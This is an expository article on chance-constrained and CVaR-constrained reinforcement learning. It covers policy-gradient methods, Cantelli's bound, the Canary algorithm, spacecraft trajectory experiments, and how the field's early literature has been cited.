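Their remedy is to minimise the cost of safe runs only. In a simulation, a delivery robot had to reach its target safely with a probability of 0.6. The standard policy sometimes gave up and otherwise took a long, safe route, with an average cost of 21.8 in successful runs. The new policy reduced this to 19.7, though its failed runs could have high costs. However, the planner needs each run's accumulated cost to decide which runs to count, so that cost has to be added back to the state. This brings back the larger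 computation that a single failure state had avoided.

The probability of failure remains difficult to limit over runs without a fixed end. A system with a 0.1 per cent risk of failure at every step has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 steps but only about a 0.005 per cent chance of lasting 10,000, so a fixed limit on the probability of failure over an endless run is often impossible to meet. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) describes finding a policy without conservative approximations as an open challenge even when such a limit can be met.

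## Learning under a limit on the tail of total cost

A table of remaining budgets works when the model is known and there are few states. A walking robot meets neither condition, because its joint angles vary continuously and nobody can list its transition probabilities. Researchers therefore give the policy a fixed form, often a neural network, and adjust its parameters θ after observing some runs. Under a limit on the tail of total cost, those adjustments depend on high-cost runs, which the designer wants to be rare.

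Borkar and Jain's "Risk-Constrained Markov Decision Processes" (2010), an early work on such limits, maximises performance in an MDP while capping the CVaR of a cost. It gives an offline algorithm for finding the policy and sketches a version that learns. Chow and colleagues (posted 2015, journal version 2018) trained parameterised policies under a CVaR limit and under a chance constraint. They described risk-constrained problems as neglected and named Borkar and Jain's paper as one of only a few exceptions.

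### Estimating the gradient from runs

To reduce the probability of a violation, the algorithm needs its gradient, which shows how the probability changes with each parameter. The probability of a run is a product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the system's probabilities for its responses. Only the policy's probabilities depend on θ. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the unknown system terms drop out of the derivative. The result is

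∇P(C > d) = E( 1{C > d} × Σ ∇ log π(a | s; θ) ).

Here π(a | s; θ) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, the sum is over the steps of a run, and 1{C > d} equals 1 if the run exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. The algorithm replaces the expectation with an average over sampled runs.

In the earlier two-step example, the first step costs 0 or 6 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses between a sure cost of 6 and a gamble that costs 12 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The limit is 10. Suppose the policy gambles with probability p₀ after a first cost of 0 and p₆ after a first cost of 6, with both currently 0.5. After a first cost of 6, the derivative of the log probability of the chosen action with respect to p₆ is 2 if the agent gambles and −2 if it takes the sure option.

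In 5 per cent of runs, the first cost is 6 and the agent gambles and loses. These runs contribute 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 to the derivative. In another 25 per cent, the first cost is 6 and the agent takes the sure option, which always breaks the limit. These contribute 0.25 × (−2) = −0.5. The derivative is −0.4, so raising p₆ by 0.1 lowers the violation probability by 4 percentage points. The same calculation for p₀ gives +0.1. The algorithm can estimate both derivatives by counting runs, without knowing the odds of the gamble.

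### Adjusting the penalty during training

The agent also has to earn reward. Chow and colleagues combine the two aims in a Lagrangian, which for a reward is

L = E(reward) − λ × (P(C > d) − ε).

The multiplier λ works like a fine for each run that breaks the limit. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy N times.
2. Change θ slightly in the direction that increases L.
3. Add to λ a small multiple of the share of runs that broke the limit minus ε, but never let λ fall below zero.

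If 8 per cent of runs exceed the cost limit when only 5 per cent are allowed to, and the step size is 10, λ rises by 0.3. It falls when the share drops below 5 per cent. The designer therefore does not have to guess the right penalty before training. Having to guess it was one of Ray and colleagues' objections to penalties.

As in the doorway example, even the right fine may not determine the policy. In the version of the two-step example where the gamble earns a reward of 10 and 15 per cent of runs may break the limit, the best policy has p₆ = 1 and p₀ = 0.5. Raising p₀ from 0 to 1 adds 5 to the expected reward and 0.10 to the violation probability, so at a fine of λ = 50 every value of p₀ scores the same. As λ moves around 50 during training, the policy can therefore swing between gambling too much and too little, and reach the right mix only on average.

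A CVaR limit requires one more number, the trial threshold ν in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. Suppose α is 0.95, ν is 20 and the CVaR limit is 25. Of 100 runs, 8 have a total cost above 20, and their excesses sum to 40. Since more than 5 per cent of runs exceed ν, the algorithm raises it, and over many updates ν moves towards the VaR. The CVaR estimate is 20 + 40/(100 × 0.05) = 28, which is 3 above the limit, so λ also rises. In the policy's gradient, each run above ν counts in proportion to its excess.

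Chow and colleagues prove that, with probability one, these updates converge to a locally optimal policy, one that no small change in θ can improve. The proof relies on the threshold ν changing fastest and the fine λ slowest, so that the threshold can settle while the policy is almost fixed, and the policy can settle while the fine is almost fixed. Step sizes of 1/k^0.6 for ν, 1/k^0.8 for θ and 1/k for λ at the k-th update would meet their conditions. A chance constraint needs only the step sizes for θ and λ.

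The theorem assumes that every run ends within a fixed number of steps and that some policy stays strictly below the limit. It does not establish how many runs the algorithm needs to converge or how often the agent will break the limit before then.

"Locally optimal" also refers only to policies of the chosen form. In the basic algorithm, the policy depends on the state but not on the cost so far, which can rule out the best policy, as in the two-step example. A second group of algorithms adds the remaining budget to the state and applies the fine at the end of any run that has used up the budget. These are actor-critic methods, in which one part of the program, the critic, learns to predict future costs and so reduces the noise in the policy updates. Their convergence proof requires the critic's error to shrink to zero, which may not happen when the critic can only combine a fixed set of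 features.

### The experiments of Chow and colleagues

In one of Chow and colleagues' tests, a buyer must purchase goods within 20 periods. The price starts at 1, and in each period it doubles with probability 0.65 or halves with probability 0.35. Waiting costs 0.1 per period, and a discount factor of 0.95 reduces later costs. The total cost must stay below 3 with probability at least 0.95. The algorithm used 500,000 simulated runs, and the researchers then tested the trained policy on another 10,000.

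The published formula charges the buyer the larger of 5 and the current price. The lowest possible total cost would then be about 3.07, so no policy could meet the limit. The paper describes the 5 as a maximum, so the intended charge is probably the smaller of the two.

The other test was a realistic problem in personalised advertising, where Chow and colleagues report that their CVaR-constrained algorithms kept worst-case revenue above the company's yearly target. This is evidence for the CVaR method rather than the chance constraint.

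### Why rare violations make the gradient noisy

The gradient formula multiplies each run's contribution by 1 if its total cost exceeds the limit and by 0 otherwise, so the algorithm has fewer runs to learn from as the policy becomes safer. A simulator can easily produce 500,000 price histories to make up for this, but a robot cannot fall over that many times.

If p is the true violation probability, the estimated share of violations in N runs has a relative standard error of √((1 − p)/(pN)).

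| Violation probability | Expected violations in 1,000 runs | Relative standard error | Runs needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 14% | 1,900 |
| 1% | 10 | 31% | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 100% | 99,900 |

If the violation probability is 0.1 per cent, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the 1,000 runs exceeds the limit. The estimated gradient of the violation probability is then zero, so the update is based on reward alone. The formula also makes no distinction between near misses and safer runs. With a limit of 10, a run with a total cost of 9.9 counts the same as one with a total cost of zero.

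*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) compares how this noise grows under different constraints. The relative variance is on the order of 1/(pN) for the chance constraint and 1/(εN) for CVaR, because CVaR depends on the worst ε share of runs. With 1,000 runs and ε = 0.02, CVaR uses about 20 runs even if only one of them breaks the limit. The CVaR estimate is therefore less noisy than the chance-constraint estimate when a policy is already safe, but it still gets noisier as ε gets smaller.

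Their alternative uses the mean and variance of the cost. If a share f of runs has any cost, the relative variance of the estimate is of the order of 1/(fN). When every run has some cost, as with energy use, the estimate uses all 1,000 runs however small ε is. These results rest on several technical assumptions, one of which rules out cases where the terms for the mean and the variance nearly cancel.

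The advantage disappears when costs are rare. If the only cost is 1 for a fall, and 20 of 1,000 runs include a fall, the mean and variance depend on the same 20 runs as the violation count. For problems with a single failure state, like Geibel's, this method is no more stable than counting failures.

### CVaR as a stricter substitute

CVaR is never below VaR, so every policy that keeps CVaR at or below d also satisfies the chance constraint. A cap on CVaR is therefore a safe surrogate for the chance constraint, but it rejects some policies that the chance constraint allows, such as policy A from the opening example.

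When the cost is normally distributed, constraining CVaR instead of VaR is only slightly stricter. With a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 5 and ε = 0.05, VaR is 18.2 and CVaR is 20.3.

### Deriving Cantelli's condition

Let the cost have mean m and standard deviation σ, and let t be any positive number. For every u ≥ 0, a cost at least t above the mean implies that C − m + u is at least t + u, and so its square is at least (t + u)². The argument used earlier for Roy's bound then gives

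P(C − m ≥ t) ≤ E((C − m + u)²)/(t + u)² = (σ² + u²)/(t + u)².

The right-hand side is smallest at u = σ²/t, which gives Cantelli's inequality:

P(C − m ≥ t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²).

To limit the probability of exceeding d, set t = d − m and require the bound to be at most ε:

σ²/(σ² + (d − m)²) ≤ ε.

Multiplying out gives (1 − ε)σ² ≤ ε(d − m)². If m is below d, dividing by ε and taking square roots gives

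m + σ √((1 − ε)/ε) ≤ d.

For ε = 0.05, the square root is √19, or about 4.36. A cost with mean 10 and standard deviation 5 therefore needs a limit of at least 10 + 21.8 = 31.8, whereas a limit of 18.2 would be enough if the cost were normally distributed. At ε = 0.02 the multiplier is 7, compared with 2.05 for a normal distribution.

No tighter bound is possible from the mean and standard deviation alone. A cost that is 8.85 with probability 0.95 and 31.8 with probability 0.05 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and its probability of reaching 31.8 equals the bound.

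The following table gives the lowest limit that each cost distribution satisfies under each rule at ε = 0.05.

| Distribution of cost | VaR | CVaR | Cantelli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 10, standard deviation 5 | 18.2 | 20.3 | 31.8 |
| Policy A: 0, or 100 with probability 0.04 | 0 | 80 | 89.4 |
| Policy B: 10, or 25 with probability 0.1 | 25 | 25 | 31.1 |

The limits never decrease from left to right, because Cantelli's value is the largest VaR and the largest CVaR that any distribution with the same mean and standard deviation can have.

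### The Canary algorithm

Tangri and Calliess first gave their paper the title "Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization". The latest version, from September 2026, calls the algorithm Canary. It applies Cantelli's condition in squared form,

(1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (d − m)²,

together with the separate requirement that m be at most d. Without that requirement, a policy with a mean cost of 200 and a standard deviation of 5 would pass at d = 100 and ε = 0.05, since 19 × 25 = 475 is less than 100². Squaring hides the fact that the mean is on the wrong side of the limit.

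Standard learning methods can estimate the mean total cost from a run's individual step costs, but the variance depends on the square of the total. Canary splits that square into one increment per step. If y is the cost so far and the next step costs c, the squared total grows by c² + 2yc. For step costs of 3 and 4, the increments are 9 and 16 + 24 = 40, which add up to 49, the square of 7. The algorithm therefore adds y to the state and treats each increment as another step cost.

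Canary's updates build on Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017 for limits on expected cost. CPO uses the current policy's runs to predict how a small change would affect reward and cost, then looks for the best change within a trust region, a limit on how far the action probabilities may move in one update. Canary does the same with its two safety conditions. If no allowed change can bring the predicted mean cost down to the limit, Canary reduces the mean as far as possible. If the mean can be kept within the limit but Cantelli's condition can't also be met, Canary reduces the violation of that condition while keeping the predicted mean within the limit.

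Tangri and Calliess prove a bound on how badly an ordinary update can violate the two conditions. For the mean, the excess is at most

√(2δ) γ/(1 − γ)² × A,

where δ is the size of the trust region, γ the discount factor for costs, and A the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. With δ = 0.01, as in the experiments, and γ = 0.99, the factor in front of A is 1,400. Even if A is only 0.1, the mean could exceed the limit by 140. The experiments did not discount costs at all, so γ was 1 and the bound was infinite. It also ignores errors in estimating the mean and variance. The evidence that Canary is safe during training therefore comes from the experiments rather than from the theorem.

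### What Canary gained and lost

Tangri and Calliess tested the algorithm on three simulated tasks with ε = 0.02:

- EcoAnt: a four-legged robot runs forward with a limited battery, and its energy use must not exceed 150.
- PointGoal: a robot moves to a target through an area with hazards, with a cost limit of 100.
- IcyLake: an agent crosses a grid of 16 squares at a cost of 1 for each visit to an icy square, with a limit of 5.5.

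They compared it with four other algorithms. PPO, a widely used method, has no safety limit. CPO counts violations directly. CPPO limits CVaR with an adjustable penalty, and CVaR-CPO limits it with a trust region. They trained each algorithm 30 times per task with different random seeds. The table gives the average violation rate over the second half of training, the share of runs in which that rate was at most 2 per cent, and the average reward.

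| Task | Algorithm | Violation rate | Training runs within 2% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | CPPO | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | PPO | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | CPPO | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | PPO | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
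| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| | CPPO | 35.4% | 0% | 1.0 |
| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| | PPO | 30.8% | 0% | 1.0 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task, but the abstract's claim that only Canary reliably satisfies the constraint in every environment is slightly overstated. On two of the tasks, 4 of its 30 training runs missed the limit, and CVaR-CPO missed it equally often on PointGoal.

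Counting the training runs that met the limit also favours a cautious algorithm over an accurate one. An algorithm that targeted exactly 2 per cent would end slightly above the limit in about half of its runs. CVaR-CPO came close to this on IcyLake, where it averaged 2.0 per cent and met the limit in 53 per cent of runs. Its violation rate there varied over time only slightly more than Canary's, so most of Canary's advantage on that task came from targeting a lower rate.

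Canary earned about 34 per cent less reward than CVaR-CPO on EcoAnt and 28 per cent less on IcyLake. On PointGoal it earned 38 per cent less, a difference only slightly larger than its standard error. Comparing Canary with algorithms that broke the limit overstates its shortfall, because those algorithms earned part of their reward by breaking it. PPO's reward of 1,321 on EcoAnt shows how much is available without the limit, but a policy that stays within the limit might not be able to earn that much.

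The poor results of plain CPO are consistent with the argument about noise. On IcyLake, each update used 1,000 steps. Even if each run lasted only 20 steps, an update would use 50 runs, which would include an average of one violation at the permitted rate. The experiment cannot separate the effect of noise from the effects of other differences between the algorithms, such as CPO's less conservative target.

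Canary also satisfied the chance constraint on EcoAnt and PointGoal without meeting its stricter condition. At ε = 0.02, that condition requires the limit to be at least 7 standard deviations above the mean, but the median distance was 6.1 on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. At those distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the violation rate is at most 2.6 per cent on EcoAnt and 3.8 per cent on PointGoal. The actual rates were lower because the cost distributions were milder than the worst case the inequality allows for.

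The costs were still far from normally distributed. At those distances, a normal distribution gives violation probabilities of around one in a billion on EcoAnt and one in ten million on PointGoal. Tangri and Calliess found actual rates about 2 million and 30,000 times as high. This is strong evidence against algorithms that assume a normal cost, such as Yang and colleagues' WCSAC (2021), at least for tasks like these. Cantelli's bound overestimated the violation rates, which is the safe direction, by a factor of about 13 on EcoAnt and 3.5 on PointGoal.

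In a further test on IcyLake, with a cost limit of 15 and several values of ε, the violation rate settled between a quarter and a half of the permitted rate. A designer could therefore set ε above the violation rate they will accept and check the actual rate on test runs, much as Tilly and colleagues tuned CVaR for radiotherapy. This would recover some reward but give up the guarantee that made Cantelli's condition attractive.

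### Percentiles of simulated flights

A designer with a fast simulator can also estimate the percentile directly. In *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues use this approach to plan spacecraft trajectories under uncertainty. Many established methods assume normally distributed errors to convert a chance constraint into an ordinary one. Theirs only has to be able to sample the errors.

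A conventional optimiser first plans a trajectory assuming no errors. A learned policy then changes the planned thrust at each decision point and sets gains that determine how strongly the spacecraft corrects deviations from the plan. In every training episode, 512 simulated copies of the spacecraft start from different random states and follow the same thrust plan and gains. The software sorts the 512 values of a quantity such as the final distance from the target, and takes the 487th smallest as the 95th percentile. If this exceeds the limit, the episode's reward falls.

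Since each episode contains all 512 copies, the percentile is a single number computed from that episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then maximise the average reward without a formula for the gradient of a percentile. But the percentile estimate is imprecise, and the true probability of exceeding the 487th value is typically between 3 and 7 per cent.

The percentile also enters the reward as a penalty with a fixed weight. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that these penalties are not hard constraints and that the designer has to choose the weights. In the Earth–Mars problem, the weights are 40 for fuel, 400 for exceeding the thrust limit and 100 for missing Mars. No multiplier increases the penalty if the policy keeps breaking a limit, so choosing the right penalty is again difficult.

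### From Earth to Mars

The main test is a 349-day flight with 20 coasting segments separated by short engine firings. The spacecraft's starting position has a standard deviation of 1.5 million km in each direction. Each firing must stay within 0.76 km/s with probability 0.95, and the spacecraft must arrive within 577,000 km of Mars, where the planet's gravity dominates, with probability 0.95. The test also limits the spread of final positions and speeds.

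Engineers measure fuel use by the total change in velocity that the engine must produce. The 95th percentile of this total was 12.66 km/s with the learned policy, 5.5 per cent less than the 13.40 km/s for a robust optimisation method by Marmo and colleagues. The plan without errors needed 10.06 km/s, so protection against uncertainty added 2.60 km/s. All 100,000 simulated test flights reached Mars, which gives 95 per cent confidence that the probability of missing is below 0.003 per cent, if the simulation is right.

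The two methods had somewhat different goals, because the learned policy's reward did not penalise a miss inside the permitted region. Its average final position was 108,000 km from the target in one direction, while with Marmo and colleagues' method the average was within about 410 km in each of the two directions they reported. Some of the fuel saving may come from this freedom to miss the target, although the spread of the learned policy's final positions was also smaller. The policy did well on total fuel even though it trained on a substitute for it. The training reward penalised the 95th percentile of each firing, and the sum of these percentiles is not generally the 95th percentile of the total.

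Chaudhary and colleagues also trained a policy for uniformly distributed errors with the same mean and variance. The 95th percentile of fuel use rose to 13.08 km/s, and every test flight again reached Mars. The average miss roughly doubled, from 147,000 to 298,000 km, so error distributions with the same mean and variance can lead to quite different arrival accuracy.

Both policies trained without the random disturbances that affect a spacecraft during flight. The researchers added these only in testing, then increased them to find out when the policy trained on normal errors would fail. It met all the requirements until the disturbances were about 30 times their expected size, when the final positions and speeds became too spread out. At 49 times, 94.9 per cent of flights still reached Mars, just below the required 95 per cent, and at 60 times only 61.4 per cent did. Fuel use fell slightly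 as the disturbances grew, so measuring fuel use alone would not have revealed the failure.

### Landing a rocket

Chaudhary and colleagues applied the same method to a rocket that descends from 3,000 metres in 20 seconds. The policy sets the thrust every half second and must keep it within the engine's capacity with probability 0.95 at each step. Average propellant use was 4,922 kg, only 28 kg more than in the plan without errors. Wind-like disturbances absent from training raised the standard deviation of the horizontal landing position from 0.22 to 0.97 metres, just within the target of 1 metre.

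The rocket also had to descend inside a cone above the landing site, but this limit applied only to the average path. It did not restrict how often individual rockets left the cone. If hills surrounded the site, the designer would need a percentile limit on each rocket's distance from the cone's edge, which the researchers say the method could handle.

The thrust limits also apply to each of the 40 steps separately, so they guarantee much less about the whole descent. The same simulations could enforce a joint limit by recording the value at each rocket's worst step and taking the 95th percentile.

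## Which work of 1999? What the citations refer to

Researchers who write about risk limits in reinforcement learning often cite a work from 1999, but not always the same one. It may be Altman's book on constrained MDPs, Wu and Lin's paper on target values, a learning algorithm by Ralph Neuneier and Oliver Mihatsch, Mausser and Rosen's *Beyond VaR*, or Coraluppi and Marcus's *Risk-Sensitive and Minimax Control of Discrete-Time, Finite-State Markov Decision Processes*.

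None of the five works limits a percentile of a learning agent's total cost, though Wu and Lin's comes closest. The table gives one later citation of each work. Two of these citations come from *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015), whose classification later surveys repeat.

| Work | What it controls | Decisions over many steps | Learns from experience | Example of a citation |
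|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Expected costs, kept below limits | Yes | No | Wagener and colleagues, for writing a chance constraint as a constrained MDP |
| Wu and Lin | Probability of missing a target | Yes | No | Hau and colleagues, for adding the reward so far to the state |
| Neuneier and Mihatsch | A value that counts bad surprises more heavily | Yes | Yes | Geibel and Wysotzki, for a risk-sensitive learning algorithm |
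| Coraluppi and Marcus | Exponentially weighted cost, or worst-case cost | Yes | No | García and Fernández, for worst-case control |
| Mausser and Rosen | Value-at-risk of a trading portfolio | No | No | García and Fernández, for value-at-risk (1998 version) |

### Caution without a stated probability

Coraluppi and Marcus analyse the connection between two criteria for cautious control. The minimax criterion ranks policies by their worst possible total cost. The risk-sensitive criterion, in its usual form, ranks them by

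s = (1/β) log E(exp(βC)),

where a larger β gives more weight to high costs.

Policy A from the opening example costs 0 with probability 0.96 and 100 otherwise, while policy B costs 10 with probability 0.9 and 25 otherwise. With β = 0.01, A scores 6.6 and B scores 11.6, so A is better. With β = 0.1, the scores are 67.8 and 13.0, so B is better. As β grows, the scores approach the worst-case costs, 100 and 25.

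Neither criterion includes a permitted probability such as 5 per cent. The score s gives an upper bound, P(C ≥ d) ≤ exp(β(s − d)), but it is loose. For policy B with d = 20 and β = 0.1, the bound is 0.50, while the true probability is 0.10. For policy A, the bound exceeds 1.

García and Fernández mention two practical drawbacks of the exponential criterion: the best policy can change over time, and ordinary learning algorithms are hard to apply to it. Coraluppi and Marcus addressed the first. Their framework includes discounted versions of both criteria with optimal policies that stay the same over an infinite horizon, and they illustrate it with the problem of when to replace a machine. They issued their paper as a report in 1998, and *Automatica* published the final version in 1999. "Coraluppi and Marcus, 1999" can also refer to a book chapter with the same title as a second report, *Risk-Sensitive,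 Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes* (1998).

Neuneier and Mihatsch addressed the second drawback. An ordinary learning agent compares each outcome with its prediction and moves the prediction toward the outcome by a fraction of the error. They multiplied the error by 1 − κ if the outcome was better than predicted and by 1 + κ if it was worse, where κ lies between −1 and 1. A positive κ makes the agent cautious.

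Suppose an action pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. An ordinary agent's prediction settles around 5. With κ = 0.5 it settles around 2.5, where the upward pull of 0.5 × 7.5 equals the downward pull of 1.5 × 2.5. If the better payoff is 100 instead of 10, the prediction rises to 25 but the 5th percentile of the payoff is still 0, so the agent has not learned a percentile.

To learn a percentile, the agent would have to ignore the size of the error. If it raised the prediction by 0.05 of a small step after every better outcome and lowered it by 0.95 of a step after every worse one, the prediction would settle near the 5th percentile. Neuneier and Mihatsch's κ is not a probability, and Geibel and Wysotzki point out that there is no explicit formula for its effect on the learned values. A designer therefore cannot calculate which κ would keep violations below 5 per cent.

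### Value-at-risk without a sequence of decisions

Mausser and Rosen, of the Toronto firm Algorithmics, wrote for managers who want to change a portfolio's VaR as well as measure it. They describe three tools: VaR contribution, marginal VaR and trade risk profiles.

Suppose a bank has two uncorrelated positions whose daily standard deviations are 300,000 and 100,000 dollars. Under the normal approximation, the portfolio's 99 per cent VaR is about 736,000 dollars. The first position contributes 90 per cent of it, because it accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. The second contributes only 74,000 dollars, although its standalone VaR is 233,000. Marginal VaR is the rate at which the portfolio's VaR changes as a position grows. Increasing the second position by 1 per cent adds about 740 dollars.

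A trade risk profile plots the portfolio's VaR against the size of one trade. If a bank holds a position with a VaR of $233,000 and adds a second whose returns have a correlation of −0.8 with the first, VaR falls and then rises as the second position grows. The minimum is about $140,000, reached when the second position's standard deviation is 0.8 times that of the first.

Mausser and Rosen work out these tools first for the normal approximation and then for simulation, using a portfolio of currency contracts and one with options. In a simulation, VaR is the loss in a single scenario, so each position's estimated contribution can depend on what it happened to lose in that scenario. Another set of random scenarios may give quite different estimates, and Mausser and Rosen discuss this sampling error.

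The quantity is therefore right, but the paper has no Markov decision process and no learning agent. Its date also depends on the version. García and Fernández cite a 1998 article, while the 1999 paper comes from a conference on computational intelligence in financial engineering.

### The two halves of the constraint

Wu and Lin minimise the probability that a total accumulated over many steps misses a target, and they include the remaining target in the state. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) uses nearly the same recursion to optimise VaR, and differs mainly in its discounting.

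Other researchers have used Wu and Lin's work for both calculation and theory. *Risk Minimizing Strategies for Revenue Management Problems with Target Values* takes its method for computing policies from Wu and Lin, and credits Boda and Filar (2006) with showing that the same approach leads to VaR and CVaR over several stages. In *各期間毎に目標をもつ多段決定過程* ("multistage decision processes with a target for each period"), Kira and Fujita credit Wu and Lin with correcting earlier work on the problem. Kira and Fujita illustrate the problem with portfolio managers, who often care more about a probability than an average. This explains why the criterion is useful in finance, but it is not evidence that Wu and Lin took it from finance.

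Wu and Lin's problem has only one objective, which is to make a miss as unlikely as possible. An agent under a chance constraint, by contrast, can use the permitted risk to earn more reward, as in the two-step example.

Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel (2008), in *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming*, explain how planning to make a target as likely as possible differs from planning under a probability limit. In the first case, the agent can choose the best action in each state separately, provided that the state includes the reward so far. With a probability limit, the best action in one state can depend on how likely the agent was to reach the others, because the limit applies to all of them together.

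Their example has two decisions and a final payoff of −1, 1 or 10. The agent must maximise the expected payoff while keeping the chance of a positive payoff at 50 per cent or more. Without randomising, the best policy has an expected payoff of 1.12 and a 52 per cent chance of a positive payoff. With randomising, the best policy has an expected payoff of 1.32 and a chance of exactly 50 per cent. If the agent must instead meet the 50 per cent requirement separately in each of the two intermediate states, the best expected payoff falls to 1.29 with randomising and 0.92 without.

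Altman's book covers maximising a reward under a separate limit, which Wu and Lin's paper does not. In Defourny and colleagues' example, the payoff comes only at the end, so the probability of a negative payoff is an expected cost. The linear programme for constrained MDPs can therefore find the policy that earns 1.32. For a limit on accumulated cost, the planner must first add the remaining budget to the state, as in Wu and Lin's method.

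Wagener et al. cite Altman and Chow et al. when they rewrite a limit on the probability of failure as a limit on expected cost. They prove the equivalence themselves, and Geibel and Wysotzki had used a similar construction for undiscounted risk in 2005. The Altman citation therefore supports the general framework but does not show where the conversion came from.

Geibel and Wysotzki cite another work of 1999, by Feinberg and Shwartz, on problems with two criteria and different discount factors. Feinberg and Shwartz proved that these problems have an optimal policy that may randomise and change over time up to a certain step but is fixed and deterministic afterwards. Geibel and Wysotzki could not use their algorithm because it requires both discount factors to be below 1, and a true failure probability is undiscounted, with a factor of 1.

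### One idea in four categories

García and Fernández divide safety criteria into four groups: worst-case, risk-sensitive, constrained and other. Limits on a probability or percentile appear in all four:

- Under worst-case criteria, they describe Heger's α-value, which ignores bad outcomes that are rare enough.
- Under risk-sensitive criteria, they describe Geibel and Wysotzki's probability of reaching an error state.
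- Under constrained criteria, they give a formula for a chance constraint.
- Under other criteria, they list value-at-risk, alongside measures such as the Sharpe ratio, as a tool from financial engineering.

They do not connect these entries. A reader who looks up "value-at-risk" finds Mausser and Rosen and two later works, but no formula and no learning algorithm that uses VaR. The learning research in that category concerns other measures. One algorithm by Morimura and colleagues estimates the whole distribution of returns and uses CVaR, but García and Fernández note that it had proved effective only on a simple problem with 14 states.

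The classification is reasonable if the aim is to group algorithms by how they work. For example, García and Fernández classify Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm by its weighted sum of value and risk. But Geibel and Wysotzki were trying to maximise value while keeping risk below a limit, so their work would fit at least as well under constrained criteria. The classification is misleading as a history of ideas, because the only entry named "value-at-risk" is the one from finance.

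### A probability that an average is high enough

The chance constraint in the survey is

P(E(R) ≥ α) ≥ 1 − ε,

where R is the return, or total discounted reward, and α is a required level of reward, not a confidence level. If the model and the policy are fixed, E(R) is a single number. The probability that it is at least α is then either 0 or 1, and for any ε below 1 the formula only requires the average to be high enough.

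Suppose a policy earns 100 in 90 per cent of runs and loses 100 in the rest, so its average is 80. With α = 50 and ε = 0.05, the policy satisfies the formula with certainty, although it loses 100 in one run in ten. It fails a chance constraint on runs, P(R ≥ 50) ≥ 0.95.

García and Fernández say they treat the expected return as a random variable, and they cite Delage and Mannor. This makes sense for Delage and Mannor's problem, where the 95 per cent refers to possible models, each with its own expected return.

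Even then, a policy can fail the formula while meeting a limit on runs. Suppose there are two models, with weights 0.9 and 0.1. In the first, a policy always earns 60. In the second, it earns 60 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 36. The policy fails the formula because its average is at least 50 with a probability of only 0.90. But across both models, a run earns less than 50 with probability 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, which is within a 5 per cent limit.

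The survey's definition of "return" makes the formula harder to read. García and Fernández describe the return as the *expected* total reward, but the equation beside that description gives the total for a single run. If R in the formula already meant an expectation, taking its expectation again would change nothing. Seven years earlier, Defourny and colleagues had written the limit on runs without this ambiguity, as P(R > 0) ≥ 0.5.

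### How the classification spread

Wachi and colleagues repeat the four groups in their 2024 survey and again give value-at-risk as an example of "others". They then describe seven common formulations of constraints. One limits the expected total cost, and another requires the total cost to stay within its limit with probability 1. None caps the probability of exceeding that limit at a small value such as 5 per cent. Their joint chance constraint instead caps the probability of entering an unsafe state, and they describe it as studied especially in control theory.

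Their mathematics could cover the missing case. They define a remaining budget and prove that the total cost is within its limit exactly when the final budget is not negative. This holds for every run, so the probability that the cost stays within the limit equals the probability that the final budget is not negative, whatever level the designer requires.

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, also retell García and Fernández's classification, but they move Geibel and Wysotzki to the constrained group and leave value-at-risk out of their examples of "others", which are higher moments and the probability of ruin. They also write that Altman introduced constrained MDPs in 1999. Altman's 1999 book is the standard reference, but the idea is older. García and Fernández cite a 1992 work by Altman for it, and the theorem that K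 constraints require randomising in at most K states dates from 1989.

Some papers cite finance directly. In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (AAAI 2024), Jiang, Mai and colleagues cite Lucas and Klaassen (1998) for VaR, which they describe as keeping the chance of a violation small. Their chance constraint requires the probability of exceeding the cost limit to be at most α. Later in the paper, they reverse the inequality inside the probability, which with α = 0.05 would require at least 95 per cent of runs to break the limit. The rest of the paper leaves little doubt that this is a misprint.

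They also use "CVaR" loosely. Their constraint bounds the average amount by which cost exceeds a fixed limit, counting runs within the limit as zero. With a limit of 20, this average is 3.2 for policy A and 0.5 for policy B, whereas the policies' CVaRs are 80 and 25.

### Evidence of use and evidence of priority

A citation is evidence that the authors knew a work when they wrote the paper. It is weaker evidence that they got the idea there, since authors often look for a standard reference after they have defined the problem. An earlier publication date alone is even weaker evidence, because it only makes influence possible.

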